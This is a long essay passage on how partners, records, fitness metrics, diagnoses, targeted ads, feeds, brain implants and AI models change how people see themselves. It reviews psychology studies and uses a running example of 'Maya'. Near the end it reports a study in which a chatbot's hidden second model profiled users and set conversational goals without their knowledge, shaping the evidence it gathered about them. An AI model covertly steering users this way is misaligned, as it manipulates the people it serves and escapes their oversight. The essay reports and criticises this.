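For the self-concept, it matters more whether these effects last than whether people notice the change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to prefer the face they wrongly believed they had picked, but the effect was gone a week later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied political attitudes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people at Lund University mark on a scale how far they agreed with twelve policy proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of Swedish schools. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, so that someone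 who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to disagree with it. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected just under half of the altered ones.

Everyone then rated the proposals again on paper, a few minutes later and after about a week. When people had accepted a false answer, their new rating was on the false side of the scale 73% of the time at first and 41% a week later. For answers that the researchers had not changed, the figure after a week was 12%.

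The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the tablet altered answers at random but participants decided which false answers to accept, and they presumably accepted the ones they cared least about. About a quarter of all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected, were on the false side after a week. A few minutes after the deception, these ratings had moved on average nearly 13 points out of 100 further towards the false answer than the unaltered ratings had. A week later, the difference was nearly 5 points. That is a modest shift, but it came from a few seconds of false information about participants' own opinions, with no argument for the other side.

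Strandberg and colleagues also tested whether explaining a false answer strengthens its influence. They asked half the participants only to confirm each answer and the other half to confirm it and give reasons. Among people who had accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further towards it than those who only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. The result is uncertain, though, because the difference in the first experiment was not statistically reliable across all the altered answers taken together. It does fit older findings that people persuade themselves when they have to make a case. If Maya's sister asks, "Why do you think you've always been such a carer?", Maya will start looking for examples, and she may do more to convince herself than her sister could.

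How open someone is to the other side's candidate is closer to being part of their self-concept than a view about school funding is. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues made people appear more open in this way than they had said they were. Most of the first 136 participants accepted this and gave reasons for it, and two online samples totalling 955 people gave similar results. At least for the moment, people saw themselves as more open. Being open-minded is flattering, though, and the researchers suspect the results might have differed if they had described the same answers as "wishy-washy".

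Bem's theory explains these results, since participants seem to have inferred their attitudes from what they took to be their own behaviour. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several other possible explanations. People may change a preference to relieve an uncomfortable conflict, remember an option better because they think they chose it, or repeat a supposed choice to be consistent. The deception also did not always affect later decisions. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in how the Argentinians intended to vote, although earlier work in Sweden had found one.

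Choice blindness also shows a limit of first-person authority. When one of Strandberg's participants said a week later that she agreed with a policy she had once opposed, she may well have been right, because by then she did agree with it. But she could have been quite wrong about why, which is a substantial matter in Cassam's sense.

### Partners who bring it out

A husband or wife may have decades to influence someone, far longer than a psychologist has with a participant, and in that time their opinion can change how the person behaves as well as what she believes. In 1977, Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid had men talk by telephone to women they had never met. They first showed each man a photograph of an attractive or an unattractive woman and falsely told him that she was the one on the line. The women knew nothing about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's side of the conversation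 found the supposedly attractive ones warmer and more sociable, presumably because the men had treated them in a way that encouraged this.

Drigotas and colleagues (1999) applied this idea to couples and called the result the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's belief that he was releasing a figure from the stone. Suppose Maya wants to be a patient person but often isn't. Her husband sees her as patient, or nearly so. He asks her to help their son with his homework and steers her away from the conversations in which she snaps. She behaves patiently more often, gets better at it, and after some years is closer to the person she wanted to be. Across four studies, people who felt their partner saw and treated them in line with their ideal self also tended to have moved towards that ideal and to have better relationships.

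The couple studies found associations, which depended largely on what people believed about their partner's behaviour. A happily married woman may say, simply because she feels good about her life, that her husband brings out the best in her and that she has grown as a person. Personal growth could also make a marriage happier. The idea that partners shape each other is plausible, but these studies don't prove it.

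The name is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that a true self already exists inside the person, like a figure in marble. The theory requires only that the person has an ideal of her own. A husband who treated Maya as a born nurse when she longed to be a great trial lawyer might change her just as much, but toward his ideal rather than hers.

Partners may influence each other even when neither of them has a view to impose. Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024), in *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, put people in groups of four, in which each person talked to each of the others, and had them rate themselves on a list of traits before and after. Two people's self-ratings tended to be more alike after they had talked. The more alike they became, the more they had enjoyed the conversation and wanted to talk again, but only if both had moved. (Researchers have since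 run a version in which a chatbot is the partner.)

Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, pointed out that Welker and colleagues had no comparison group of people who did not talk, and argued that statistics alone could produce the result. Most people describe themselves in broadly similar ways, for instance as more honest than cruel. The first time they rate themselves on a long list of traits, random variation in their answers hides some of this similarity. The second time their answers vary less randomly, so more of the similarity is visible and two strangers will seem to have converged. Izuma and Kakinuma had people rate themselves on the same 60 traits repeatedly without talking to anyone, and their self-ratings did converge. So did the ratings of another group, who had judged only how positive each word was.

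Welker and colleagues then collected the missing comparison group. In their *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, they report that 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart and without a conversation, also became more alike. Those who had talked converged more, but after one conversation the difference was only 0.28 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped almost entirely. After a conversation, people also moved a little towards the typical self-description, which the comparison group did not reliably do. Some of the convergence may therefore come from each person moving towards the average rather than towards their partner. The researchers recruited the comparison group afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random, so even this small effect could shrink in a better test.

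Someone can influence how a person sees themselves without being present. *The effects of perspective taking primes on the social tuning* describes an earlier experiment in which people pictured an older relative before reading an article about premarital sex. Those the researchers had nudged to take another person's perspective described their own views on sex as more conservative. This resembles Mead's idea that people carry an audience with them.

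### Why people hold on to what they already think

The psychologist William Swann argued that people resist changing their self-concepts to match the views of whoever they are with, because a stable self-concept helps them predict how others will treat them and decide what to do. According to his self-verification theory, people look for confirmation of what they already believe about themselves, even when the belief is unflattering.

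In 1992, Swann and colleagues reported that, as the theory predicts, married people with a low opinion of themselves were more committed to spouses who shared that opinion than to spouses who thought well of them. In a later study by the same group, people in dating couples felt closest to partners who thought highly of them, whatever they thought of themselves. Swann suggested that dating is partly a test of whether one is acceptable, whereas spouses need to know whom they are living with. The marriage study looked at couples at only one point in time, so it can't rule out that living with someone who thought badly of them gave some people their low opinion of themselves.

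People who want their self-views confirmed still enjoy praise. Swann's later work with Kwang, which pooled many studies, suggests that people with negative self-views feel better after a compliment but find criticism more believable. An adviser who tells a despairing man that he is wonderful may therefore cheer him up briefly without changing his self-concept.

People also resist others' views of them through their behavior. Swann and Hill (1982) had an accomplice tell people who saw themselves as dominant that they seemed submissive, and vice versa. When people got a chance to respond, they acted even more in line with how they saw themselves, and their self-ratings hardly changed. Self-ratings changed more among people who had no chance to respond. When Maya's sister calls her "not a fighter" in conversation, Maya can argue, and arguing is itself evidence that her sister is wrong. She can't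 do this with the results page of a personality test.

In Swann's theory, people hold on to their existing view of themselves, while in the Michelangelo phenomenon they move towards a better self. Both can be true, despite the apparent conflict, if partners mostly succeed when they treat a person as slightly better than she thinks she is, in a direction she already wants to go. If Maya's husband told her that she was the most patient woman alive, she would probably doubt his judgement rather than change her view of herself.

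### What makes an influence strong or weak

Whether a person adopts someone else's view of her probably depends most on how sure she is of her self-concept. Swann and Ely (1984) paired people who saw themselves as outgoing or shy with interviewers who expected them to be the opposite. Those who were sure of their self-concept behaved in line with it. People behaved as the interviewer expected only when they were unsure of their self-concept and the interviewer was confident of the expectation. In the Lund experiment, participants had rated their confidence at 70 out of 100, on average, for the altered answers they later corrected and at 56 for those they accepted.

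Caring about an issue seems to protect people less than one would hope from accepting a false answer as their own. In *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) measured how extreme people's attitudes were, how central these were to them and how committed they felt. Only extremity predicted whether someone would correct a false answer presented as their own. If self-concepts work in the same way, a person like Maya, who is fairly tender and fairly combative, is easier to talk into either description than someone who is strongly one or the other, however much the question matters to her.

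Sources that people trust influence them more. Marchant and colleagues found that participants were readier to object when the experimenter seemed incompetent. In choice blindness studies, people have especially good reason to trust the false information, because it is presented as a record of their own answer. But trust does little to protect people from empty descriptions. They often accept a vague personality sketch that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

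There is little direct evidence on whether repeating a view of someone makes them more likely to adopt it. Miller and colleagues' schoolchildren were told many times that they were tidy, but the study did not compare them with children who were told once. The best hint comes from Welker and colleagues, whose participants differed from the comparison group about twice as much over all their conversations as after the first. But those conversations were with different people, so the result shows at most that influence can add up, not what happens when one person keeps saying the same thing.

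Saying something about oneself in public makes it harder to take back. In 1992, Dianne Tice had students answer questions as if they had a particular trait, such as being emotionally responsive. Students who answered in front of an observer later rated themselves as more like the part they had played than did students who answered anonymously. Maya might tell the head of her firm that she is leaving because she is "not a fighter", perhaps only to resign tactfully. She would still have said it aloud, in her own words, to someone who will remember it, and she might repeat it the next time a friend needs a lawyer.

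## How do devices, scores and categories change how people see themselves?

The head of the firm may soon forget that Maya said she wasn't a fighter, but the email in which she repeated it will still be in her account in ten years. People keep much of what they know about their lives in emails, calendars, photographs and fitness apps. Some of these tools only store a record, while others turn it into a score, use it to sort people into types, or choose what to show them next. All of them can affect what someone believes about herself without holding a conversation with her.

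### A notebook as part of a person

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a written record can be part of someone's mind. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even though his brain would have been the same.

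Information that a person could look up counts as a belief only if it meets certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this fourth condition is necessary. They also claim that Otto himself extends into the notebook. Most people accept that beliefs they aren't currently thinking about are part of who they are, and Otto keeps some of his on paper. If Clark and Chalmers are right, interfering with the notebook could be as serious as interfering with Otto.

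Clark and Chalmers were concerned with facts such as addresses, while Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed selves*, applies their argument to life stories. He accepts Schechtman's view that people condense their pasts into a narrative, and points out that they often need a photograph, a journal or a spouse to remember what happened. If memory helps to make up the self, and memory is spread across objects and other people, then the self is too. His strongest cases involve memory disorders. One patient with amnesia remembered events better after reviewing pictures from SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that takes photographs automatically.

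Heersmink also describes a study in which five people with cognitive impairments compared their full set of SenseCam pictures with 24 that their partner had chosen and narrated. Three of the five preferred the full set. One woman was annoyed because her partner had picked things that meant something to him and not to her. He was holding her in her identity, in Lindemann's sense, but had slightly misjudged what mattered to her.

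Several philosophers accept that minds can extend but deny that persons do. Lynne Rudder Baker objects that a person made of an ever-changing collection of parts would not last through time. Heersmink replies that a photo album may last longer and change less than the memories in anyone's brain. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, considers arguments from several accounts of personal identity over time and concludes that the self cannot extend. Whoever is right, Otto's self-concept depends on the notebook, so anyone who rewrites it can change what he believes about himself.

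Robert Clowes updated the example to make this point, as Osler recounts. His Cloud-Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. The app's company introduces a subscription, and the free version stops storing personal lists and recommends popular tourist spots instead. Otto doesn't know about the change, so when he wants to visit somewhere he loves, he looks in the app and sets off for a place he may never have liked.

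The new entries meet the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since Otto still depends on the app, can consult it easily and trusts it. They fail only the fourth, because he never accepted them. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe what somebody else had put in his notebook, but gave no definite answer. Clowes's example is a good reason to insist on the fourth condition, because without it a company could give Otto new favourite places by replacing a file.

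A record can also mislead even when every item in it is genuine. Osler's example is a phone that assembles years of family Christmas photographs into a short film with sentimental music. The film makes the family look loving, perhaps because the software left out the angry faces or nobody took pictures during the arguments. Someone who has left an abusive relationship might begin to doubt her memory of it after watching such a film.

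A record can also correct a person's distorted view of themselves. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people's sense of who they are during depression. A woman who feels that she has always been miserable and always will be could see from a mood tracker that her last four episodes each lifted within weeks. But Osler also imagines someone who has recovered from many years of depression, and whose diaries and artwork from that time make it harder for her to see herself as happy. Her record may be as accurate as the first woman's, but it is now a poor guide to what she is like.

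### What gets counted

In 2007, Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the Quantified Self, a network of people who track things like their sleep, diet and mood. Its motto is "self-knowledge through numbers". Osler agrees that people can learn things from tracking that they could not otherwise know. Women have used symptom-tracking apps to help their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a condition that doctors often miss. A log of forty bad days in three months is harder to dismiss than a patient saying she is often in pain. The log can also restore her trust in herself if she had started to wonder whether she was exaggerating.

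A tracker measures what its sensors can detect or what its user can easily enter, and people tend to treat that as a measure of what they care about. Osler notes that someone who calls herself a bad sleeper may now be asked how many hours her Fitbit shows. That number doesn't show whether she wakes up rested. The tracker doesn't record qualities such as patience and courage, so they may come to matter less in how she sees herself. It also leaves out her circumstances. A low step count shows that Maya hardly walked this week, but not that her firm kept her at her desk until nine.

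In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how a score can also change what people want. Value capture begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. She finds a simplified version of one of these values, often a number, in her surroundings and adopts it unchanged. It then comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life.

Suppose Maya wants to be well. To her, that means her back not aching, sleeping through the night, and having some energy left for her son after work. She can't easily tell from day to day whether she is getting closer to this, so she buys a watch and sets a target of 10,000 steps a day (a figure that goes back to the name of a 1960s Japanese pedometer). She starts walking to work. After two months she considers whether her back is any better, and she is ready to try something else if it isn't. Nguyen has no objection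 to this, because Maya is using the number as a stand-in for something she values more, and she checks whether it is working.

Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases in which a person describes her value as she always did but uses a metric to judge whether she is living up to it. For example, a woman might still say her aim is "being well" but now use the step count on her watch to decide whether she is. She gives up her Thursday swim, the only thing that ever helped her back, because it adds hardly any steps, and she paces the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 when she could be asleep. If she eventually said her aim was 10,000 steps, the metric would have replaced the value altogether.

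Her self-concept changes too. After a week of 6,000-step days she decides that she has become lazy, although she carried her son's bicycle up four flights of stairs and dug over the garden. The watch counted her steps correctly, but "lazy" is her own interpretation, based on a standard she would have rejected if someone had proposed it before she bought the watch. Harford (2025), in *The relentless rule of my fitness tracker*, describes a milder version of this effect. His watch gives him credit for walking and running but barely registers a hard session at the gym, and he feels drawn away from exercise that "doesn't count".

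It is harder to say how often this happens. Nguyen describes a couple who, on holiday with one of his relatives, skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their step goals. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, though they may have just preferred walking to opera. He has better evidence from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how a magazine's rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to choose between schools with different missions, which made many of them think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to take it for granted that they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Nguyen acknowledges that some of these students were being prudent, since employers look at the rankings too. But Espeland and Sauder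 found that a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

People also buy trackers because they want a push. *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to Nguyen, offers some grounds for optimism about using game-like scores to improve fitness or to share housework more fairly. Nguyen accepts that people often consent to value capture and benefit from it. He also doesn't object to values that come from other people, since everyone's values start with family, religion or culture. He worries that institutions design metrics to work for millions of people, and that someone who adopts one unaltered stops adjusting her values to her own life. On his account, Maya could keep the watch and the target as long as she started asking about her back again.

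### Diagnoses that change the people diagnosed

People, unlike rocks, can find out how others have classified them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result a looping effect. Experts describe a kind of person, and people who learn that they belong to it start to think of themselves and behave differently. The description then no longer quite fits, so the experts revise it, and the next people to receive the label respond to the new description.

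Hacking's main example was multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s. Then a bestselling book and a television film made one patient, "Sybil", famous, and therapists began to look for the condition. Unhappy people learned from therapists, television and one another how someone with multiple personalities behaves. The first patients of this period usually had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17. Clinicians added the larger numbers to their account of the disorder, so later patients and therapists expected them. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual included the condition in 1980 and renamed it dissociative identity disorder in 1994.

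A self-fulfilling description changes the person it describes, but a looping effect also changes the idea behind the description. If Maya becomes a carer because her sister calls her one, the idea of a carer stays the same. In Hacking's example, the patients changed and so did the idea of what was wrong with them.

Many clinicians instead believe that the disorder results from severe childhood trauma and that earlier psychiatrists failed to recognise it. Better detection could explain much of the rise in diagnoses, but it is a weaker explanation for why the typical patient went from having three personalities to 17. Hacking did not think the patients were faking. They were in real distress, and the diagnosis gave them a way to understand and express it.

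Endometriosis is different because the tissue that causes the pain grows the same way whatever anybody calls it. But the diagnosis may still change how a woman sees herself. If relatives and doctors have told her for years that she makes a fuss, she can now say that she was ill and coped with more pain than they realised. People can fight for a category that is imposed on others.

### Advertisements and feeds

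An advertisement can imply a description of the person who sees it, as Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found in *An Audience of One*. They studied behavioural targeting, in which companies choose advertisements for people based on what they have searched for, read or bought online. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advertisement for a made-up restaurant, Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that it had been chosen because of their browsing, told others that it had been chosen because of their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

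Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students who believed a restaurant advertisement was based on their browsing were more likely than the others to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender had no such effect. In another experiment, people who believed they were shown an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product because of their browsing came to see themselves as greener. They also became more interested in giving money to an environmental charity, which suggests that the advertisement did more than make the product attractive.

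Self-perception theory offers an explanation, because a targeted advertisement looks like evidence someone else has collected about a person's own behaviour. Age and gender provide no such evidence, since millions of people share them.

The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* offers some reassurance by reporting that targeting has to be accurate to have much effect. Advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves. But in the restaurant experiment, the label only had to be plausible. Everyone saw the same advertisement whatever they had looked at, so the claim that it reflected their browsing was false. Someone who hikes twice a year would find it plausible that she is outdoorsy, and might well come to see herself that way after seeing such an advertisement.

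The effect also requires people to know that a company has targeted them. Advertisers introduced a small blue triangle to mark targeted advertisements, partly to ease worries about privacy. It could also make the advertisements more powerful, although few people seemed to know what it meant when the study came out.

Many targeted advertisements are unflattering, such as those for wrinkle creams and diets. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, a dissertation from the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared flattering and unflattering advertisements, with and without personalisation, in an experiment with 120 people. It found "some support" for the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements can temporarily shift a person's self-concept. The evidence is thin because each of the five conditions had only about 24 people. The experiment was designed to test whether the shift happens because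 people feel such advertisements expose them in public, but the results did not support that explanation.

A social media feed selects hundreds of posts a day for its user, and those choices imply a description of that person. In 2022, Angela Lee and colleagues published an interview study of TikTok users, many of whom saw their personalised feeds as a picture of themselves. The researchers compared the feed to a crystal because users felt it reflected several sides of them and changed as they did. Users also recognised parts of themselves in strangers' videos, which can comfort someone with an unusual interest or an illness that nobody around them shares. The interviews show how users understood their feeds, but not whether the feeds were accurate or changed anyone.

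A feed is a questionable guide to who someone is because it partly causes the behaviour it reflects. Osler uses the term "narrative railroading" for the worry that algorithms can push people's stories about themselves too firmly along one track, as in her example of the pottery clips. Suppose Maya, after a dreadful week in court, watches three videos by nurses. The next day the feed shows her ten more, and within a month they make up half of what she watches. She concludes that nursing must matter to her, since she can't seem to stay away from it. She would discount this evidence if she knew that someone had pushed her into watching, but it is hard to notice that the software has been choosing what she watches in the evenings.

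Osler supports this worry with an argument and examples, and the TikTok interviews don't test it. A good way to test it would be to give some users a feed that kept showing them a passing interest and others a feed that stopped showing it, then ask both groups months later to describe themselves.

### An implant that predicted seizures

*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes an experimental trial in which fifteen Australians with epilepsy received an implant designed to predict their seizures. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed the device. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a wire through the neck carried the signals to a unit under the collarbone. Software that had learned each patient's patterns estimated the risk of a seizure and sent the result to a handheld device, which used lights and sounds to warn the patient to take medication or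 get somewhere safe. The implant did not stimulate the brain, so any effect on how patients saw themselves had to come from the information or from living with the equipment.

In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the patients, five in person and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 could do things he had previously avoided, such as playing cricket, but he didn't think it had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

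The change was much deeper for Patient 6. She had always hated her epilepsy, which had led to depression and teasing. The device felt "like an alien at first", but she later compared it to a teddy bear that was there every night at bedtime. She could bake and take a bath safely, she slept better, and she made decisions without worrying about what might happen. She said of the device, "It became me", and that with it "I found myself".

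Patient 3 had a very different experience. She had had seizures since she was sixteen but mostly pretended they didn't exist, and she did not think of herself as an epileptic. Her device "was always beeping and always red". She had previously felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange, sick and different from other people all the time. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again.

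Both women received estimates of how likely a seizure was. Patient 6 took her warnings to mean that she could now live as she liked, while Patient 3 took hers to mean that she was a sick person. Their situations may have differed too, since a light that is nearly always red doesn't help someone judge when it is safe to take a bath. But Patient 3's case shows that accurate information can harm someone by destroying a self-concept she had managed to live with, even if it was partly a pretence.

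Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might be justified in refusing such implants to patients who already have self-image problems connected to their illness. It isn't clear that this rule would have picked out the right patient. Patient 6 had also suffered from how her epilepsy made her feel about herself, yet she gained the most. Better preparation, which Gilbert and colleagues also recommend, would have helped both women.

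NeuroVista later ran out of money, and the participants had to give up their implants. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one of them over six years. With the device, she had felt more capable of acting and deciding for herself. After surgeons removed it, she reported a lasting trauma, because she had lost abilities she had come to regard as her own. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook believe this is the first reported case of its kind, and they suggest that the removal may have violated her rights as a patient. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, she lost part of herself. Even if they are wrong, she lost something she had built her life around, and unlike Cloud-Otto, she knew exactly what was missing.

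Researchers disagree about whether such reports show that a person's identity has changed. Gilbert and colleagues write of a "rupture of patient identity", but they also warn that six interviews can't support general conclusions and that a patient's account of how she has changed may not be accurate. Gilbert himself has been a critic of stronger claims. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, he argued in 2018 that much of the talk about deep brain stimulation changing people's personalities had little first-hand evidence behind it. (Deep brain stimulation does act on the brain directly, through electrical pulses.)

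Part of the disagreement is over what "identity" means. Nobody doubts that the woman who left the hospital was the same woman who had gone in. When Patient 6 said the device changed "who that person was", she was answering Schechtman's characterization question, and her self-concept had certainly changed. It is harder to establish whether her character had changed too. Gilbert and colleagues treat her feeling that she could do anything as a possible sign of a distorted view of her abilities. But some of those abilities were new, since she could now take a bath without the danger she had faced before. She also said she had become better at making decisions. Her family could have helped to check this, but the researchers interviewed only the patients.

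## When should a person trust an adviser's view of them over their own?

If Patient 6's family had denied that the implant made her better at making decisions, the researchers would have needed a way to tell who was right. She knew how sure she felt when she decided something, but her family saw how her decisions turned out. Settling a disagreement like this takes evidence that doesn't depend on either side's opinion. Such evidence is hard to get for most traits, but psychologists have found it for a few.

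### What friends judge better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and worse on very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes her test of this on 165 volunteers. They took an IQ test and held a leaderless group discussion, which showed who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to stern experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies, and coders watched the videos for nervous movements.

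The volunteers' own ratings matched these measures better for anxiety and self-esteem, and their friends' ratings matched better for intelligence and creativity. The two matched equally well for talkativeness and assertiveness. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that friends were accurate only in a relative sense. They rated the volunteers even more generously than the volunteers rated themselves, but the people whose friends praised them most scored highest on the tests, unlike the people who rated themselves highest. If a friend calls Maya brilliant, she learns little unless she knows how that friend describes other people.

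One speech and one IQ test are a crude measure of a personality. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, used a more natural measure, a recorder that participants wore for four days and that intermittently captured the sounds of their daily lives. Participants and those close to them were about equally accurate overall in judging the participants' behavior. Participants better judged how much they argued, but those close to them had a more accurate idea of how often they went to class.

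Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire drew from her results the rule of thumb that we should trust people about how pessimistic or regretful they tend to be, but trust their friends about whether they are selfish or charming. By that rule, Maya is probably the best judge of how frightened she feels in an emergency, but her colleague's opinion should count for more on whether she acts sensibly, because Maya very much wants to believe that she does.

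### What computers can infer

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared friends' ratings of people's personalities with predictions made by software from the pages those people had "liked" on Facebook. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for a friend's ratings. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they line up perfectly.) If the scores follow a bell curve, the software would rank two random people in the same order as their own answers about 69% of the time, and a friend would do so about 66% of the time. The friends had filled in a much shorter questionnaire, which may have made their ratings less accurate.

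That software had to learn from thousands of other users' Likes and test scores. A language model can judge someone's words without that training, though early results were weak. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts. The models' estimates correlated with self-ratings at 0.29 to 0.33, which would put two people in the right order about 60% of the time.

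Newer results are better but uneven. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models transcripts of people saying whatever was on their minds or keeping short video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings typically do, and the average of the models' scores agreed most closely. But Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, got weak and inconsistent estimates when they simply asked GPT-5 mini to score 518 interviews. They got much better estimates when they trained a model on some of the interviews and the speakers' test scores. In its best run, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

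The 0.72 may overstate the model's accuracy. The interviews came from five separate studies, of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, students and others, each with its own questions. If these groups differed in their average scores, a model could do fairly well just by recognising which group a speaker belonged to. But Zhu and colleagues measured personality with only ten questions, so some of the disagreement between GPT-5 mini and the speakers may be due to the short test.

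Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, studied psychological problems rather than ordinary personality. For about two weeks, 108 people spent a minute a day describing the most significant event of their day. Six models' ratings of who had more problems than whom correlated with the speakers' own ratings at 0.42 on average. The correlation fell to 0.28 for whether someone was having a worse day than usual. A model with a fair idea of what a person is generally like may therefore be a poor guide to how they are on a given day.

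These studies mostly score a machine's judgments of people against what those people say about themselves. This is a reasonable way to check whether the judgments are accurate at all, but it can't show that they are more accurate than people's own, because every disagreement counts as the machine's mistake. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, for example, reports that two models consistently rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rated themselves. The models may have rated people too low, or people may have rated themselves too high.

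The studies also don't show that a machine understands someone better than their friends do. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later acknowledges that Wright and colleagues did not test this. They compared their models with the agreement that earlier studies had found between people and those who know them.

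A better test is to compare how well the two views predict something that neither the person nor the machine scores. Youyou and colleagues found that their software's personality scores predicted a few outcomes, such as drug use, better than people's self-ratings did. Wright and colleagues report that their models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Trusting such scores for career advice would require them to predict career outcomes better than self-ratings do, but the University of Michigan notes that nobody yet knows whether they could do this for careers or relationships.

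### A profile of one's values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied conversations more like Maya's. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot designed to act like a curious friend. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire about their values. A language model then read each person's chats, predicted that person's questionnaire answers and gave reasons for its predictions. In a long interview, participants compared the predicted answers with their own.

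The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time, but two random answers would be that close 44% of the time. When participants saw both value profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. Some of those five had good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought she had stuck too much to the middle of the scale because she is Korean.

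Some of the model's reasoning was poor. It inferred that one man didn't care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It rated another man's concern for his country's security at 2 out of 6 because the subject had never come up. He had rated it 5 himself, but when he read the explanation, he began to agree with the model's rating: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

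Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. He had no good reason to change his mind. His first answer may have been wrong, since people do tick boxes carelessly, but people seldom discuss national security when telling a friend about their day, so his silence was hardly evidence. By contrast, a woman who had given herself 5 for caring about nature got a 2 from the model. She used its answer to draw her own distinction, deciding that she did care but wasn't doing much about it.

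A chatbot's view of a person can also affect the evidence for that view. The companion paper *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) explains that before every session a second model read the whole chat history, updated a profile of the user and set goals for the next conversation. Participants didn't know this until the interviews. If the profile described a user as neglecting her own needs, Day might ask her about that, and her answers would add more about it to the profile.

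Bioethicists have proposed using a similar system when a patient can't speak for herself. Doctors then usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on a patient's own writing, such as her emails, and on her past medical decisions to predict which treatment she would choose. They did not test it, so their paper doesn't show whether it would be more accurate than surrogates.

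### "It describes me perfectly"

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving his students a personality test and, a week later, what he said were their individual results. They rated the accuracy of these results at 4.26 out of 5 on average. All of them had received the same text, which Forer had put together mainly from a newsstand astrology book. It told them, among other things, that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. This was the original demonstration of the Barnum effect.

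Most of the statements were true of the students, so agreeing with them wasn't especially foolish, but they were also true of nearly everyone else. A description is evidence that its author knows something about Maya only if it fits her better than it fits other people, and she can't find that out just by reading it and agreeing.

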